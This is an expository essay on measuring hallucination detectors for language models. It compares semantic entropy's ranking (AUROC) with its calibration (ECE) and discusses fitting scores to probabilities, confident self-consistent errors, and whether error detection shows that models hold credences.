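*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured both AUROC and ECE for six hallucination detectors. It tested them on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) to questions from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge (school-level science). Three of the detectors are relevant here: SemE, which is discrete semantic entropy; self-consistency, which measures how much the claims in five samples overlap; and self-evaluation, which asks the model to rate its own claims.

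| Detector | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SemE, after score correction | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.390 |

Semantic entropy has the lowest ECE of the detectors, 0.083, and nearly the worst ranking, but the low ECE is weak evidence that its scores are good probabilities. Cherif computed the entropy of five samples and divided it by $\ln 5$, giving a score from 0 when all the samples agree to 1 when they all differ, and treated that score as the probability that the answer is wrong. A four-to-one split gives 0.31, but nothing in the calculation shows that such an answer has a 31% chance of being wrong.

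Cherif's "score correction" replaces each score with 1 minus the score, because entropy on these models was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Five identical samples then get a 1, meaning certain error. The best-calibrated detector in the benchmark therefore treats agreement as a sign of error, the opposite of how semantic entropy is meant to work. Cherif suggests that small models repeat common misconceptions and frame their correct answers in more varied ways. The evidence for any pattern is weak, because with 600 answers the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.024, so 0.527 is hard to tell from chance.

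Cherif also writes that the reversal does not affect calibration, which is wrong. If ten answers all have a score of 0.2 and two of them are wrong, the ECE is 0. Reversing the scores to 0.8 raises the ECE to 0.6.

A detector that barely ranks answers can get a low ECE if its scores stay near the overall error rate. The models got 56.5% of the questions wrong, so a constant score of 0.565 would have had an ECE of 0. Self-consistency scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, far too low as probabilities of error. The eighth of the answers with the highest scores averaged 0.43 and were wrong 73% of the time, and the eighth with the lowest averaged 0.07 and were wrong 36% of the time. Adding 0.3 to every score would nearly close both gaps and remove much of the calibration error. The AUROC would stay at 0.638, compared with 0.5 for a constant score.

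Semantic entropy did better in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared AUROC and ECE for several uncertainty scores on clinical questions and found that semantic entropy had the strongest overall performance. It also did well on Llama 3.2 3B, which is no larger than the biggest model in HalluScan, so model size can't fully explain the reversal there.

### From entropy to probability

ECE needs a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability, and entropy doesn't supply one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore rescales each score with an order-preserving function before calculating ECE. The choice of function can change the result, so an ECE for raw entropy partly measures the function. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly uses AUROC alone because agreement between samples is coarse and can rise with accuracy without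 equalling it.

A better approach is to fit the function to answers that someone has already marked. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use Platt scaling, which turns a score $s$ into a probability of error

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

and chooses $A$ and $B$ to fit the marked answers as well as possible. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It can use any function that never reverses the order of the scores, although it may create ties, as *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) points out.

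The fitted scale comes from the marked answers, and a different set of questions can give a different scale. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})}$$

AUROC reflects only the last fraction, but the probability also depends on the accuracy $a$. If zero entropy is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, an answer with zero entropy has the following chance of being right.

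| Accuracy on the marked questions | Chance that a zero-entropy answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.96 |

The same ten identical samples can therefore get a probability of 0.25 or 0.96, even when the AUROC is the same. Accuracy varies widely in practice. In HalluScan, the models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong but only 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Thresholds that Cherif fitted on TruthfulQA had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge.

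A fitted scale sometimes carries over to new questions. Jenane and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an entropy based on answer embeddings, then used reinforcement learning to train one version of Qwen2.5 7B to state probabilities of error close to the fitted ones, and a second version with a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, which they had not used in training, the two versions had almost the same AUROC, 0.667 and 0.669, but the ECE was 0.03 for the version trained on entropy and 0.33 for the other. This is one of the clearest examples of similar AUROC with very different calibration, though it comes from a single model.

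Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, applies the same reasoning to grouped phrases. In his clinical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, which add up to 0.60 for the urgent state. An equivalent prompt might split the 0.60 into 0.20 and 0.40. Grouping by meaning removes that difference, but 0.60 is still the probability that the model will say the patient's state is urgent. After calibration on separate cases, the probability that it is urgent might be 0.51.

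### Fitting a threshold

Someone who only wants to flag unreliable answers doesn't need a probability, but still needs data to set the cut-off. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, observe that existing detectors, including semantic entropy, rely on an empirical threshold. Their own method sets the threshold using a calibration set of questions that the model answers reliably, so a user can choose the false alarm rate in advance.

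For a single score, the method counts how many calibration questions have a score at least as high as the new question's. If 4 out of 99 do, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05, and a user who accepts false alarms on 10% of reliable questions would flag the answer. Li and colleagues combine the p-values of several scores and use stricter cut-offs, because testing several scores creates more chances for a false alarm.

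A p-value of 0.05 means that 5% of reliable questions score at least this high, not that the question has a 5% chance of being reliable. If 10% of questions are unreliable and half of those score this high, then out of every 100 questions, 5 unreliable ones and 4.5 reliable ones would be flagged. A flagged question would then have about a 53% chance of being unreliable.

Also, the guaranteed false-alarm rate applies only to reliable questions, which Li and colleagues define as those where at least 18 of 20 sampled answers pass the word-overlap test, with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. The calibration set therefore leaves out a question that the model gets right in 15 of 20 samples, and questions like that tend to have higher entropy. A filter could refuse many of their correct answers and still meet the guaranteed rate on the reliable questions.

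### Sensitivity and bias in human confidence

Psychologists who study confidence distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, from bias, which is her overall tendency to be confident. A single number can mix the two, and Fleming and Lau recommend measures of sensitivity that bias can't affect. One is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which treats a person's confidence ratings as scores for her own answers. The AUROC of a language model's confidence is calculated the same way.

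They warn that such measures depend on how good the person is at the task. Someone who is guessing can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because she got the right ones by luck. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* adds that differences in task performance can create false correlations between people's sensitivity on different tasks. A person who is good at both memory and perception tasks may seem to have a general talent for judging her own answers when she is only good at the tasks.

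A language model with perfectly calibrated credences, half at 0.5 and half at 0.6, has an AUROC of 0.55. On easier questions, with perfectly calibrated credences, half at 0.8 and half at 0.99, its AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC rises even though the model's credences are equally well calibrated in both tests.

Psychologists correct for this by comparing two measures of signal strength relative to noise. The first, $d'$, is the strength of the signal a person uses to do the task. The second, meta-$d'$, is the strength that an ideal judge of her own answers would need to produce the same confidence data. If the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.7, the person loses 30% of the available evidence when rating her confidence. The calculation assumes bell-shaped signals, which suit simple perceptual tasks better than open questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language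 Models* (2025) uses a simpler correction. Alongside AUROC, it reports how far each method falls short of the best possible ranking with the same number of errors.

Fleming and Lau point out that a bias-free measure is better only when there is a reason to exclude bias. A researcher who asks how strongly a model believes something has no such reason, since the overall level of confidence is part of the answer. Measuring that level requires a scale with a fixed meaning. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment, whereas a rating of 0.7 can be checked against how often the person is right. Like the rating of 4, a semantic entropy of 0.69 can't be checked this way until someone fits the scores to answers marked right or wrong.

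## Does successful error detection show that a model has credences?

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models can often tell whether their own answers are correct. In their discussion section, Farquhar and colleagues take the success of semantic entropy to suggest that models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues argued, although "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

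Semantic entropy separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than asking the model does, with a mean AUROC of 0.790 compared with 0.698 for P(True). The argument is that the score comes almost entirely from the model's own answers, so the information about where the model is likely to be wrong must come from the model, and that the model therefore has this information even if it can't report it well when asked.

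The second step is roughly right. GPT-3.5 may have contributed some knowledge of its own when it grouped the answers, but it judged only whether two answers agreed, not whether either was true. The third step is weaker. Suppose a teacher asks ten pupils for the date of a battle and gets six different dates. The teacher learns that the class doesn't know the date, and the disagreement predicts errors, even though each pupil may have a high credence in her own answer.

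### Ten runs of one model

Ten samples are like the ten pupils in that no run has access to the other nine. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. But for a short answer, each run already computes much of the spread across possible answers. If a model gives "David" a probability of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 among other names, it computes those numbers before the software draws a token, but no run adds up the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning or computes the entropy.

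The comparison with the pupils fits better when a model reasons before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage preceded them. Separate runs can therefore settle on different opinions about the same question. High semantic entropy across ten such runs may come from ten fairly firm opinions that differ, rather than one uncertain opinion.

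Models also have trouble describing the spread of their own answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise in one reply the range of answers they might give, and found that they could do so honestly when independent samples were drawn explicitly. Even explicit samples may not be enough, since the P(True) prompt in the *Nature* study showed the model ten of its own answers and P(True) still ranked answers worse than semantic entropy did. Farquhar and colleagues report that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so this gap may be smaller in larger models.

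### Repeated mistakes

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked to divide a third by a half. It read "a third" as 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The sampled answers agreed, so the semantic entropy was zero. Farquhar and colleagues' method cannot catch consistent errors like this, which they attribute to causes such as misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

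Consistent errors aren't evidence that a model lacks credences. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a credence near 1 in a false claim. But these errors do limit how well a model can detect its own ignorance, and AUROC is a poor measure of how common they are. When a share $f$ of the wrong answers have zero entropy, AUROC can't exceed $1 - f/2$. The *Nature* average of 0.79 therefore allows $f$ to be as high as 0.42. A detector would get that score if it couldn't distinguish 42% of the errors from correct answers and caught all the others.

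A detector with no invisible errors could also have an AUROC of 0.79. This would happen if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.14 standard deviations apart. Every score would then be a weak signal of whether the answer is wrong. In the first case, the spread of answers would expose some gaps in the model's knowledge perfectly and others not at all. Counting the wrong answers with zero entropy would help tell the two cases apart.

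Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the two kinds of error separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same as the greedy answer. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal states for one question set and tested it on the other.

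| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability of tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |

If the *Nature* models behaved like these, an AUROC of 0.79 would mean that about 22% of their errors were self-consistent, though this is only a rough guide because the models and sampling settings were different. The first column also shows that P(True) and the probe pick up some signs of error where the samples all agree. The models therefore contain information about their mistakes that never affects the spread of their answers. This supports the idea that models have some self-knowledge, but counts against treating semantic entropy as the measure of it.

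Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 50, and 30 of each model's errors are self-consistent. The highest possible AUROC is 0.85 for the small model and 0.70 for the larger one, even though the larger model is wrong half as often.

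### How common confident errors are

How common consistent errors are depends on the total they are compared with. In strong models, they are a small share of all answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on rewordings of the same items and found that 5.24% of 23,170 observations were consistent but wrong. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three rewordings.

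They are much more common as a share of errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six labs, found that models stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, or 72%. The share fell to about half after a provisional re-marking. Stated confidence is not the same as agreement between samples, but the two seem connected. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that when researchers resampled the confident errors of instruction-tuned models ten times, the models repeated the same invented answer every time for 68.4% of the errors.

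In the same study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the low score, because the six main models in the *Nature* study were also instruction-tuned. Sampling settings may also contribute, since *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The questions matter too. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58, with average entropy close to zero for both right (0.060) and wrong (0.115) answers.

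A repeated error does not always reflect a firm opinion, however. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 got 28% of the distinct cases confidently wrong for everyone who ran the test. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases. If a model always picks option C, even when shuffling puts a different claim there, it is consistent about the letter rather than the claim.

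In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models made confident errors on questions they could answer. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then added a harmless scenario to the prompt, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these errors the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy was one of the three measures of certainty they used. If low entropy means high credence, adding a harmless scenario sometimes changed the model's opinion from a right answer to a wrong one.

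*MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing agents, interprets repeated errors as false beliefs. Each question came with two sets of documents, and models were 3 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model, to make an error on the second set if they had made one on the first. Differences in difficulty between questions could produce part of this effect without any beliefs. If a model has a 60% chance of error on half of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest, and every attempt is independent, the ratio is about 3.1.

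### The philosophers' standards

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean that models literally have the same kind of mental state that people have. The best argument for such states would be that they best explain models' abilities. Keeling and Street find this plausible but unproven, because statistical patterns in language may explain the same abilities. Even internal states that track the truth would not prove that a model has credences, since they could be desires whose strength happens to correlate with what is true.

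Keeling and Street also ask whether the spread of a model's answers would reveal its credences if it had any. The model's weights would presumably fix its credences, but the spread also depends on the temperature and sampling method, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution would avoid this distortion. The *Nature* study used truncated sampling, which did not avoid it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and other cities 0.08, the 90% cut-off leaves only "Paris", so the measured probability is 1 and the entropy is 0.

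Keeling and Street say that, even with the right settings, nobody has explained why credences should show up as answer frequencies. People's credences usually don't show up that way. Someone who is 60% sure that the answer is Paris will probably say "Paris" every time you ask, not six times out of ten. The formula that derives a credence from yes-or-no answers also leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which express degrees of confidence too, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

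Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for a belief-like state inside a model, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across related claims, and uniform, meaning that it works the same way across subjects. The model should also use it to decide what to write.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, AUROC comes closest to testing accuracy. But for credences, they ask for accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and AUROC is not one. Under a strictly proper rule, a person expects the best score only by reporting their real credences.

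Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why accuracy is not enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a model's beliefs from its internal states, with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Semantic entropy could have the same problem. A model might give consistent answers about subjects that appear often in its training data, and inconsistent answers about obscure ones, without assessing its own reliability.

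### Coherence across related claims

A test of coherence would have to sample answers to several logically connected questions, in separate conversations, and check whether the cluster probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and a credence of 0.8 that he was born in Denver, given that he directed it. Its credence that the film's director was born in Denver should then be between 0.72 and 0.82, because the cases in which Fincher directed it contribute 0.72 and the cases in which someone else did contribute at most 0.1.

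Researchers have run similar tests on the probabilities that models state. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked seven frontier models against the law of total probability, which implies that someone who gives 0.4 to wind, 0.75 to rain if it is windy and 0.25 to rain if it isn't should give 0.45 to rain. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of a wrong answer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models for forecasts about stock returns and computed the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse. Neither test shows whether cluster probabilities are coherent.

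A failed test would not prove that a model lacks credences. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's numbers can be incoherent either because its underlying beliefs break the laws of probability or because the measurement distorts those beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence for it to be useful to talk about beliefs.

### Response to evidence

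An experiment on how a model responds to evidence would have to show that a cluster probability moves in the right direction and by about the right amount when the prompt contains relevant information, and doesn't change when the information is irrelevant. If a model thinks two answers are equally likely and then reads evidence that is three times as likely if the first is true, its probability for the first should rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

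*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared changes in models' credences with those that Bayes' theorem requires. Larger models followed the theorem more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between their consistency score and the logarithm of their size. But every model changed its credences too little. A model that makes half the required change in log-odds would go from 0.5 to 0.63 in the example above. Like AUROC, a consistency score based on correlation would miss this error, because halving every change leaves the correlation the same.

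Other results are less encouraging. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident when they had evidence that fitted the question, but that irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence when it should have had no effect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as strategy games went on. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether updating correctly over time should be a condition for having beliefs.

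### Use in the model's choices

To show that a model uses the confidence that semantic entropy is meant to measure, an experiment would have to find that entropy computed from ten samples predicts what the model does in a separate run, such as hedging, looking something up or declining to answer, after controlling for question difficulty. It would also have to change the internal state behind the spread of answers and show that the model's choices change as a result.

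The closest experiment so far used a different measure of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with four answer options and an option to abstain. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and used the difference to shift its activity towards high or low confidence on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence.

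This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but the result is partly built into the method. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the push partly encoded a tendency not to abstain. They also found that the models' stated confidence predicted abstention independently of the option probabilities, even though it was worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. A signal with a lower AUROC can still help explain a model's choices.

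Smolin and Wilder tested whether models use credences, without looking inside the models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief about the case, and used some of the responses to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

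The strongest models also acted consistently across equivalent decisions. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. GPT-5.6 Terra used a threshold close to that whether the prompt described a bet, a penalty for mistakes or a minimum probability. Gemma 3 4B used different thresholds for the three descriptions.

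### Partial evidence or a useful correlation

The argument for counting a good ranking as evidence of credences is that credences would produce one. If a model were less sure of some answers than others, and tended to be less sure of the wrong ones, its answers would tend to vary more on questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy also detects errors in trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic without task-specific training, so whatever it measures is not confined to one subject. Beliefs come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standards can be met to different degrees, so partly meeting one standard should count as some evidence.

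The opposing view is that a score can rank right answers above wrong ones without reflecting any self-assessment by the model. A question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones, so a system that guesses will scatter its errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only if one particular wrong answer gets most of the probability. When errors are more scattered than that, agreement is a sign of truth, whether or not the system assesses its own reliability. Answer length, which nobody takes to be a credence, can also separate right answers from wrong ones.

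Semantic entropy's success at detecting errors does little to settle whether a model has credences, because both views predict it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has credences. She also thinks an AUROC near 0.8 is 90% likely if the model has credences and 60% likely if it doesn't. Seeing that result should raise her probability that the model has credences from 50% to 60%. If she thought the result was equally likely either way, it shouldn't change her probability.

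How much further evidence is needed depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street treat it as a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, so for them the important experiments change a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein also look inside the model, partly because they thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if its actions fit the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. On that view, which Smolin and Wilder take no position on, their results are already strong evidence that the most capable models have credences.

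The interpretationist test does not directly depend on whether a model's answers are true. If a model kept betting that a third divided by a half is 6, and acted on that answer in other ways, it would have a high credence in a false claim. The mistake would lower the AUROC of semantic entropy, but the consistent betting would be evidence that the model has credences.
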